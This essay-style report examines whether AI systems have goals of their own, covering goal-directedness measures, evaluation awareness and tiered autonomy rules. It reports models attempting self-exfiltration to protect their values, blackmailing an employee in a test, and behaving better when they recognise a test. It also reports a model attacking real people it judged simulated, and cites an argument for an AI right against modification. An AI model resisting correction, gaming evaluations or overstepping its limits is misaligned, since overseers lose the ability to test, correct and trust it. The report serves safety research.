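Richard Ngo argued that agency arises only if training selects for it. He also distinguished the objectives a system was designed or selected to do well at from the goals it has itself. Insects, for example, help maintain complicated societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, and they needn't have any goal concerning the society. Ngo thought some game-playing programs were probably similar. An agent could even gain a lot of power by playing the stock market well, without having power as a goal.

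Suppose a phone company uses an agent to handle complaints. During development, the company selected the agent for closing complaints by keeping whichever version closed the most. A manager then gives the agent a delegated goal, which is to pay refunds to customers who are owed them. The agent may have neither goal and may only have learned to write clear, polite replies, which happen to settle most complaints. Or it may have learned to close complaints by any means that works, such as wearing customers down. The number of closed complaints would be high in either case.

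Ngo doubted that existing theories could separate these cases. Nearly any behaviour maximises something if the observer can choose freely what to count, and Dennett's intentional stance predicts well only if the observer already has some idea of the goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares models with animals. An observer can usually guess that an animal is feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating. Nobody has a similar list of likely goals for language models, and observers are also unsure what the models believe. If the agent closes a complaint that the customer still disputes, it may have an unwanted goal, or it may have misread the customer's last email.

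The same paper notes that a model that only converses takes no separate actions to compare with its words, and suggests that models with more opportunity to act may be easier to study. This complicates the plan to build tools first, because doing so little makes a tool safer but also gives researchers less evidence about its goals.

### Five marks of an own goal

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed signs that a system's goals are its own, though no single observation settles the question. Wheeler's handbook chapter *Autonomy* starts from three signs that the philosopher Margaret Boden suggested. A system has more autonomy if its experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, if it generated those mechanisms itself, and if it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler finds these signs useful but incomplete, because a fully autonomous agent would also need a life-plan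 of its own, and explaining what makes a plan one's own presumably requires an account of the self.

Other writers put more weight on how a goal holds up under pressure. Together, these proposals suggest five signs that a goal is a system's own. The goal persists when instructions change, overrides instructions that conflict with it, and stays the same across settings. The system acts to protect the goal, and can reflect on it and revise it. The complaints agent could show any of these signs without having a goal of its own.

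Persistence alone does not show that a system's goals are its own. If the manager withdraws a rule that complaints should close after seven days and they still close on the seventh day, the cause may be a timer that a programmer forgot to remove from the scaffold. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) attributes even seemingly emergent behaviour, such as the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012, to complex randomness or error. The timer can close complaints in only one way, so it has no further effect once the manager disables the function that closes them. An agent pursuing closed complaints might instead start urging customers to withdraw them.

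An agent that acts against an instruction may still be following a goal someone gave it. Suppose the manager tells the agent to leave all complaints about roaming charges open for the lawyers, and it closes them. The scaffold sends the model notes from earlier work, and one from last spring reads "clear the whole backlog by Friday". The agent is following a delegated goal that everyone has forgotten. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn that what looks like a lasting agent may depend on which earlier text a user carries forward. In this case, deleting the note would stop the agent from closing the complaints.

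Stability across settings is better evidence, but the agent may close complaints early in every department because they all use the same standing instructions. What models say about themselves can also be stable. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) had models choose which quality to improve from pairs drawn from a set of 32. They favoured moral qualities, then a clear and coherent understanding of themselves, and put self-esteem last. This order largely held whether or not the improvement required giving something up, and whoever did the choosing. But stated values are a poor guide to conduct. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models said they would encourage in a situation with the values they expressed when advising the user, and found that reasoning before the reply didn't reliably make the two match.

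Varying behaviour does not rule out a goal. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the honesty of the late version of o3 varied, but its tendency to do what the grader rewarded was stable.

Role-play can look like the fourth mark, protection. Suppose someone in marketing writes a prompt casting the agent as "Max, the closer who never loses a case". When the agent reads that a stricter model will replace it, it hides some open complaints from the auditor. It may be continuing a story about Max, and may stop once the prompt describes a different character. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) holds that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models, which fairly describes a case like this one. A delegated goal can also lead to protection, since an agent told to clear a backlog can't do so after someone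 switches it off.

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus information about new training that conflicted with its existing values. In reasoning that the researchers could read, the model wrote that openly supporting animal welfare might lead Anthropic to train this value out of it. In one setting, it tried to copy its network to another location in 35% to 80% of cases, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. This large difference is good evidence that the model was protecting its values. But those values presumably came from Anthropic's earlier training, some of it deliberate. If so, they count as the model's own goals only because it held on to them when its developers appeared to change their minds.

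The fifth mark is the easiest to imitate in words. The complaints agent might write, "I have been closing cases too quickly and will now put customers first", then close them just as quickly the following week. Even a real change may serve a goal that someone else set, as when Dennis's paper-clip maker switches products because its designers told it to serve humanity.

Protection and revision also conflict. A system that perfectly protected a goal could never revise it, so no system could show both marks in full. According to Totschnig, the predominant view is that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. Totschnig disagrees, and thinks that an AI system with a general understanding of the world and itself may well change its final goal as it develops. Dennis adds that no agent has a perfect model of the world, so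 an agent might change its goal by accident.

The marks aren't independent, either. Suppose that among 1,000 complaints agents, 10 have an own goal of closing complaints, 100 have a leftover note, and all of these (but no others) show the first three marks:

```
chance that an agent with all three marks has an own goal
    before deleting the notes:   10 / (10 + 100)  =  9%
    if it carries on afterwards:                    100%
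```

Testing the agent in another department would barely help distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same result. In practice the second figure would be lower, since other faults could also survive the deletion.

### Critics who think the aims always come from outside

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) disputes the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and examines itself, and that machines currently can't do these things. On this view, calling AI a collaborator blurs the difference between persons and artefacts. Rehak adds that calling AI systems independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and deploy them. This warning is useful because a phone company shouldn't be able to blame its software for refunds it never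 paid. But Margaryan offers little evidence about what machines can do, and today's agents do write plans, check the results and change course, though it is disputed whether this amounts to forethought.

Rehak gives more of an argument, saying that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside, that their outputs vary only because developers build in randomness, and that operators correct them when they fail to serve their purpose. "From outside" could mean that the causes of a system's goals lie outside it, which is true, but also largely true of people, whose goals owe a lot to their genes and upbringing. It could also mean that somebody outside chose the goals. Only this second meaning would be reassuring, and it is false of the video-game program that ran past the coin. Rehak could rightly call that program's behaviour an error, but the program still headed for the wrong place quite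 competently.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) argues that the idea of an all-powerful general intelligence that can't recognise when its orders have become absurd is contradictory. A person whose plan keeps failing can step back and ask whether it still makes sense, and so take responsibility for it as their own. Language models, the paper argues, are "plot extenders" that continue what earlier text has set in motion and can't experience the plot itself as incoherent. On this view, AI did not go rogue in the Hugging Face break-in or when an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee in a test.

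This is a good account of Max. It is hard to test as a claim about all language models, because a model that did question its orders might only be extending a plot about a conscientious assistant. The contradiction also disappears if intelligence consists of separate abilities, since a system could then be excellent at breaking into databases and poor at asking whether it should. Reflection also doesn't guarantee safety, because people sometimes think carefully about a terrible plan and then adopt it. Archer and Suhendra agree that these systems still pose risks, so they disagree with Bengio, for example, more about the explanation than about whether to worry.

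### Whether there is an owner

Perrier and Bennett raise a different difficulty, that an agent built on a language model may not be unified enough to own a goal. The model stores nothing from one call to the next, may answer the same prompt differently, can give very different output after small changes in wording, and interacts with the world only through text. They propose four conditions for identifying an agent: an observer should be able to tell it apart from its surroundings, follow it through a single run, recognise it in later runs, and describe it without contradiction. They argue that language-model agents have trouble meeting each of these conditions. They want developers to measure these properties before, during and after deployment, but don't oppose using such agents.

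Copying a model makes the problem worse. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) asks whether every copy would be a separate person, and what would follow if one copy received a little extra training. Sekatskaya locates the subject in a single running conversation, within which the network carries information forward. The subject's goals might then last only as long as the conversation. That could be long enough for Ngo, who thought an agent's goals should last more than a few minutes but needn't last forever.

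The identity problem matters less for safety than for philosophy. If 1,000 copies of the complaints model all tend to close cases early, customers lose the same refunds whether we count the copies as one agent, a thousand or none. The instability that Perrier and Bennett describe would protect customers only if the tendency to close cases early were also unstable.

### Ward's conditions and the functionalist case

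Ward avoids a flat yes or no by setting out three conditions for AI personhood, each of which a system can meet to some extent:

- Agency: it is useful to describe the system as having beliefs and goals, and it adapts its behaviour across many environments to achieve coherent goals.
- Theory of mind: it has beliefs about what others believe, and can use them to communicate.
- Self-awareness: it knows facts about itself, knows that they apply to it, can learn about itself by looking inward, and can evaluate itself and bring about a change.

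A system can have one part of self-awareness without another. For example, it might know that AI systems of a certain kind should send their users regular updates, but send none because it doesn't know that it is one of them. Ward considers the three conditions necessary for personhood, though perhaps not sufficient, and found the evidence about current models inconclusive. In January 2025 Ward knew of no test for the last part of self-awareness, reflecting on one's goals and changing them. Yazan's experiment has since come close, but it measures which changes models say they would prefer, not whether they can make them.

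Ward's approach is more useful for a staged plan than Margaryan's because the different abilities bring different dangers. To behave well in tests but not elsewhere, a system has to know facts about its own situation. A system that can re-examine its goals may later give up the goals it had when people thoroughly tested it. Ward adds that overly coercive control could give such a system a reason to reject its current goals.

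Sekatskaya's paper, published in November 2026, goes further. It relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of what it is made of. The paper's five criteria for a digital agent are self-preservation, starting actions without a prompt, psychological continuity over time, responding to reasons, and a stable core of character. Sekatskaya thinks current models already show self-preservation and some response to reasons, and that future systems could meet all five criteria.

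Functionalism offers a strong reply to the charge that AI only imitates having goals. If something inside a network steers its behaviour just as a goal would, a functionalist counts it as a goal. But this doesn't establish that any particular model has such a goal, and the evidence for self-preservation is weaker than Sekatskaya acknowledges. Some of that evidence comes from Claude models, in which concepts such as "threat" and "survival" became active when a shutdown notice appeared, but a model would also need those concepts to follow a thriller. The shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues doesn't clearly support a drive to survive either.

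Sekatskaya concludes that AI agents should have a right not to be modified without their consent, as part of a social contract with people. A staged plan could hardly grant that right early on, because it depends on people's ability to retrain a system or take back its autonomy if the evidence is unfavorable. If Sekatskaya is right about future systems, developers have another reason to investigate whether a system would have goals of its own before they build it, since correcting it afterwards might wrong it.

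### How much ownership matters for risk

A system can kill someone without having any goal of its own. Wheeler describes how a self-driving Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software detected her six seconds before impact and classified her as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that emergency braking was necessary, but emergency braking was unavailable because the engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake erratically. People had delegated an ordinary goal to a system that couldn't carry it out safely.

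The law may not have to settle whether a system's goals are its own either. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal structure for identifying AI agents and assigning liability, calls a system goal-oriented if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, without claiming that the system feels anything when it fails. That definition seems sufficient for most purposes, because a customer who never gets a refund loses the same amount whether the agent followed a greedy manager's instructions, a forgotten note or a tendency left over from training.

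The source of the goal matters for anyone trying to fix the problem. The company can change the manager's bad instruction or delete a stored note that contains the goal. If the goal is in the network, a new instruction may have no effect, and the company will have to retrain the model, replace it or restrict what it can do. A problem in the network is also likely to be more widespread, because a bad instruction in one of the company's 50 offices affects only that office, while a tendency in the model may affect all 50 and every other business that uses the model.

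A system's own goals aren't always harmful. Ngo pointed out that a highly agentic system whose goal was to remain subordinate to people might never try to gain influence. If the complaints agent had a firm goal of being honest with customers, it might refuse a manager who told it to lie about refunds. But if training had given it a slightly wrong idea of honesty, it might also refuse an honest manager who noticed the error and tried to correct it.

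## Tests for goal-directed behaviour

Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, and a staged plan could use one as a transition criterion, a stated test that decides whether a system counts as an agent or may have more autonomy. For example, a phone company that suspects its complaints agent of pursuing something other than fair refunds would want to measure this before giving the agent more authority. The measures can distinguish between systems in small artificial worlds, but none is yet sufficient on its own as a transition criterion.

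### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and a light shows which. A system that always opens the door with the light seems to be pursuing the prize, and one that opens doors at random doesn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that also covers systems between these two. The score is based on Dennett's intentional stance and measures how much assuming a particular goal helps an observer predict what the system does.

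This requires a prediction of what a system with the goal would do, and the prediction shouldn't assume that the system is any good at reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every average result the system could achieve. For each one, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and a level of success. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) The score uses whichever of these predictions fits the system best, and states how much better it does than a blind guess:

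```
MEG_U(π) = max over m in M_U of
           E_π [ sum over D of ( log m(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

U          the candidate goal, written as a value for each outcome
π          the system's policy: its chance of taking each action
           in each situation
D          a decision the system makes
Pa_D       what that decision depends on, such as the light
|dom(D)|   the number of options in the decision
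m          a predicted policy
M_U        the set of predictions: for each achievable average
           of U, the most random policy that achieves it
E_π        the average over what happens when the system follows π
```

With two doors, each prediction in the set is simply a probability of opening the correct one. If the system does so 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%, while a blind guess gives each door 50%:

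```
correct door:   log2(0.8 / 0.5)  =  +0.68
wrong door:     log2(0.2 / 0.5)  =  −1.32
average:        0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32  =  0.28 bits
```

Logarithms to base 2 give the score in bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so in their equivalent example, where a mouse can go towards or away from some cheese, perfect behaviour scores 0.69 and 80% success scores 0.19. These equal 1 bit and 0.28 bits.

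| What the system does | Score for "get the prize" |
|---|---|
| Always opens the correct door | 1 bit |
| Opens the correct door 80% of the time | 0.28 |
| Opens the correct door 60% of the time | 0.03 |
| Opens doors at random | 0 |
| Always opens the left door | 0 |
| Always opens the wrong door | 1 |

The system that always opens the left door is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because knowing where the prize is doesn't help predict what it does. The system that is always wrong gets the maximum score because it could hardly miss the prize every time by accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score, though they don't do so.

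In larger problems, the predicted policy gives each action a probability that rises with its expected value. A single number controls how steeply it rises, so the policy can range from choosing at random to always taking the best action. A program adjusts this number until the predicted policy performs as well on average as the real system.

Doubling the value of the prize doesn't change the score, but the score grows with the number of decisions. Over ten rounds, a system that is right 80% of the time scores 2.8 bits, more than a perfect system scores in one round. Anyone comparing different tasks should therefore divide each score by the highest possible score for that task.

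A system also scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, so even an accurate weather forecaster can't be goal-directed towards rain. This result is sensible for a tool, but it depends on how the tester describes the world. The share-price predictor whose forecasts move the market would score 0 for prices if the tester's description left out the traders who read those forecasts.

### When nobody knows the goal

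Safety testers mostly worry about goals they don't know. For example, they might suspect that a video recommendation program is trying to change its viewers' tastes, but not know in which direction. To deal with this, MacDermott and colleagues score the system against every goal in some set and keep the highest score.

In the example with the doors, a tester who suspects only that the prize matters has three possible goals to consider: the system could want the prize, avoid it or be indifferent to it. Larger problems have far too many possible goals to list, so a neural network can represent the goal instead, and the program adjusts the network to improve its predictions. This search may settle on a goal that is better than similar ones but not the best. The reported score could then be lower than the true one, which is more dangerous in a safety test than a score that is too high.

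A tester can also include too many possible goals in the test. The system that always opens the left door scores 0 for wanting the prize but a full bit for wanting the left door open. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for "wanting" to perform its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. This is a problem for the study of tools, because many produce only text. The tester has to score them against a later effect of that text, such as what readers do next.

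Testing against a large set of goals also makes a match by chance likely. If a system chooses at random between two options for five rounds, it has a 1 in 32 chance of matching a given goal every time. If the tester tries 20 unrelated goals, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is 47%.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards 0. When they enlarged the target area from one square to four, the agent's score for reaching the target fell, because more kinds of behaviour would now succeed. Its score against unknown goals stayed high, because it always headed for the nearest target squares. Testing only for the assigned goal can therefore miss goal-directed behaviour when the task is easy.

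"Measuring Goal-Directedness" also proves a result that could save testers time. Suppose an agent in a shop can influence next month's sales only through this week's orders. Its goal-directedness score will then be at least as high for the orders as for the sales, so a tester can look for evidence this week. But the tester can't tell from the score which of the two the agent is ultimately pursuing.

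### Separating effort from ability

A system that opens the correct door 80% of the time may want the prize and sometimes misread the light, or it may read the light perfectly and not care much. Both get 0.28 bits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

```
                         actual result − random result
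goal-directedness = ----------------------------------------
                    result at full ability − random result
```

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm tall. One model could build an 18 cm tower if it used all its skill, but it builds a 17 cm tower. It gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choices, so it scores 0.67. A less skilled model could reach only 16.5 cm and does, so it scores 1. The second model is more goal-directed even though it is worse at building towers.

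The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, it knew the heights and only had to state how to divide the blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. In a third, it also had to build those towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of these demands.

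To estimate a model's ability, Everitt and colleagues gave it each part of the task separately. For the task of building the tallest possible tower, they recorded its errors when it only had to measure one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They took the average height of those towers as the result expected from a model using its full ability.

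The tests covered three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and each number of blocks (three, four or five). Most models did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but then built a poor tower without taking any.

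The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order was mostly the same for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. The length of the transcripts didn't fully explain the shortfall either, because Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps in one long conversation.

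Although the method is good at detecting whether a model is trying, it is a poor test of whether the model is an agent. Several models got full marks for dividing the blocks into two towers, which an oracle could do because the task only requires an answer. People want a tool to work hard on their questions, so a high score on an assigned goal is no reason to restrict the model.

A low score isn't reassuring either. A model that neglects the blocks might have no strong goal, but it might also be pursuing a different one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring carefully. The method also assumes that models make a full effort on the separate parts. If a model held back on those parts, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

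### Looking inside the model

Behaviour can also mislead when a system acts sensibly on a false belief. A driver who turns into a dead end may be trying to reach the airport with an old map. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such false beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model.

The model had to cross a grid of squares to a goal, one move at a time, with the whole grid described in its prompt. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

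It was less consistent when the grid contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, pretraining had given it a slight tendency to move towards an object that did not help with the task.

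The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

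That figure probably overstates how well the explanation works. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so some bad moves will look right on a faulty map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did (about 87% versus 82.5%).

Arghal and colleagues used another probe to look for plans in the model's internal activity. From activity recorded after the model had reasoned in writing, the probe could predict the next move 66.5% of the time. From activity before the reasoning, it could predict the next move 41.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The model therefore had some information about its route before it reasoned in writing. But the researchers could change its moves only by altering many layers of the network at once,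 so they haven't shown that the model uses the particular activity their probes read.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to detect goal-directedness itself from a model's internal activity. They trained some copies of the language model Llama-2-7B to predict a single fragment of each text, and others to predict all of it. The single fragment stood in for a distant reward, which a system can earn only by planning ahead. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems could tell the two kinds of copy apart on another set. The probe clearly detected a difference in training, but learning from one fragment per text isn't obviously similar to pursuing a distant outcome.

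### Whether the score describes the system

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits the tester's model of it, and a different model of the same system would give a different score.

Their best argument is that behaviour doesn't settle how precisely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or something yellow, or it may want to eat now or to stop another mouse from eating. All of these goals predict the same run, and a tester who separates two of them with a new experiment can always think of a third. The program that ran past the coin is a real example of this problem.

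The paper also considers two mice in one maze. A mouse that sees the other walk away from the smell of cheese has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This is a serious problem for testing agents that negotiate or trade with one another.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are weaker. They argue that in a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so every mouse counts as pursuing it. But MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives every such mouse a score of 0, which seems right. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe couldn't identify the task from a network's connections. That is a reason to doubt probes of connections,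 but Arghal and colleagues did find the goal by probing activity during a task.

A test can depend on the tester's choices and still be useful. Engineers choose the speed and the barrier for a car crash test, and other choices would give different results, but buyers can compare cars because every manufacturer faces the same test. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may have practical value if testers state their assumptions. Given their objection, a certificate would have to state which goals the testers looked for, and where, rather than say only "not goal-directed". The objection is also a reason why the company selling a system shouldn't make those choices alone.

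### Models that recognise a test

All of these measures assume that a system behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. Most models would identify a choice between two doors as a test, and they increasingly identify more realistic tests as well.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. This is strong evidence that testers can't assume such a model will treat their scenario as real.

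The figure doesn't show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that it behaved differently as a result. It also comes from a single test and doesn't show how often the same thought occurs in ordinary use. If the thought also occurred in 90% of real jobs, it would hardly help the model tell tests from real jobs. With equal numbers of each, a run containing the thought would have a 52% chance of being a test, compared with 95% if the thought occurred in only 5% of real jobs.

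Testers also can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple probe could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

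The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is newer and less complete. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the forum writer peralice, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and being told about a test is different from noticing one. Even so, a drop as large as Fable 5.2's could make a model pass a test it would otherwise fail.

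Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports the same pattern from experiments that changed how aware models were of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour increased as awareness fell. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that the effect varied between models. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of this influence.

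Models can also mistake real targets for simulated ones. During a cybersecurity test at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think that nothing is real. That seems right, and it means that bad behaviour in a test the model recognises is much stronger evidence than good behaviour.

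*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* reviews remedies including more realistic tests, less information about testing in the training data, and direct suppression of a model's awareness that it is being tested. Testers could also run each task with and without a statement that it is a test, and report the difference. A large difference would reveal a problem that neither result shows alone.

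### What a usable test would fix in advance

Suppose a company's AI assistant drafts payments for invoices and a manager approves them. The company wants to let the assistant send payments itself, but worries that it has learned to draft whatever the manager will approve, even when the amount is wrong. A test for this could be useful if the company settled five things before seeing any results.

Testers have to decide what counts as the system. If a model writes drafts for a manager to approve, the system should include the scaffold, which may save notes on which drafts the manager rejected, and any monthly retraining on approved drafts.

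The company also has to list the goals it will look for. The list should include "get drafts approved" and, for comparison, "pay the correct amount". To look for goals nobody has thought of, the company could name the outcomes that matter, such as money paid out and permissions gained, and let a program search for any goal concerning them. The program should search half of the data and calculate the score on the other half, so that coincidences don't count.

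The test environments must make the goals conflict. A supplier's genuine but surprising price rise would do this, since the manager will probably reject the correct amount. An ordinary invoice is no use, because the correct draft is also the one the manager will approve. The company could then change the manager's habits and see whether the drafts change to match, as in Kenton's test. Someone outside the company should choose some of the cases and keep them secret. Many cases should come from real work, so that the assistant has less reason to suspect a test.

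The threshold should depend on the harm that a tendency could do, because a tendency with a low score in bits can still be harmful. An assistant that chooses the approvable draft 60% of the time, against 50% by chance, scores only 0.03 bits. Over 10,000 disputed invoices, it would choose that draft about 1,000 more times than expected by chance.

Finally, the company has to state how often the test will be wrong. The table assumes that an assistant without the unwanted goal picks the approvable draft half the time.

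| Test | Harmless assistant fails | 80% tendency passes | 60% tendency passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cases, fails at 15 or more | 2% | 20% | 87% |
| 100 cases, fails at 60 or more | 3% | Almost never | 46% |

Adding cases makes the test much better at finding a strong tendency, but only if the assistant doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a quarter of the assistants with an 80% tendency recognise the test and behave perfectly. The short test then passes about 40% of all assistants with that tendency and the long one 25%, and adding more cases can't lower the rate below 25%.

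The company can't get that figure of a quarter from statistics alone. It would have to train the unwanted goal into some copies of the assistant and count how many the test catches, much as Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models trained to please a known party. If the test misses many of the planted goals, the company shouldn't use it to decide whether an assistant may send payments. A test that catches nearly all of them is much better, though a goal that training produced by accident may be harder to find than one the company planted.

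## Rules that grant autonomy in steps

A company that tests its invoice assistant for unwanted goals can still ignore the results. A rule can prevent that by stating which systems need a test, who judges the results, and what the developer may not do until the system passes. The American state laws on advanced AI are simpler and cover developers based on their revenue and the size of their training runs. Several proposals would instead apply rules based on a system's autonomy, and Anthony Aguirre's is among the most detailed.

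### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that the gravest risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, matches experts at that job but can do little else. Aguirre would let developers build systems like these under varying scrutiny. He would hold back a system with all three properties until its developer could show that people would stay in control of it.

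The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human define the properties. A system has strong autonomy if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including some nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best, or across many kinds of task if it is a general system. The number of strong properties determines the system's tier.

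| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus an off-switch that nobody can remove |
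| RT-4 | Over 10^27 operations in training, or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The number of operations, each a single step of arithmetic, measures how much computing went into a model.

Aguirre uses "Tool AI" for systems that people can control, a broader category than Karnofsky's tools. One example in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* is a bot that bids in auctions by itself. Aguirre compares such AI to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but not in the way a pet tiger is. His "passive" systems are much closer to Karnofsky's tools. They have very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.

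The condition about modification matters most because it closes a loophole. Valente's loop took only 18 lines, so a chatbot that could run a business with such a loop added doesn't count as passive. Aguirre listed GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, but the best current models, given a scaffold, complete a good share of professional freelance projects. They probably belong in or near RT-3. The tiers would therefore apply to products already on sale, for which the table has no procedure.

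Because regulation takes years, Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes changing liability first. A developer of a system with all three properties would pay for any harm it caused, even if the developer had been careful, and a victim could claim the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Developers could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, by proving that their system was weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably safe. This would give companies a financial reason to leave out one of the properties, and it would put the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the system best.

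An RT-3 system could go ahead once the authorities accepted its safety case. An RT-4 system would have to wait for an international agency to raise the computing limit, and Aguirre suggests the agency do so only when developers can offer something like provable guarantees of safety. Beyond that, he leaves the choice to a worldwide discussion informed by a much better science of AI. So the plan sets a standard of evidence for its last step but no test that anyone could run today. LawZero's safety bound depends on two numbers that nobody can measure, which suggests that such a guarantee could take a long time to develop.

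### Two ladders of autonomy

Aguirre's tiers divide autonomy into strong and weak. Other researchers divide it into more levels, so a rule could grant a system autonomy one level at a time.

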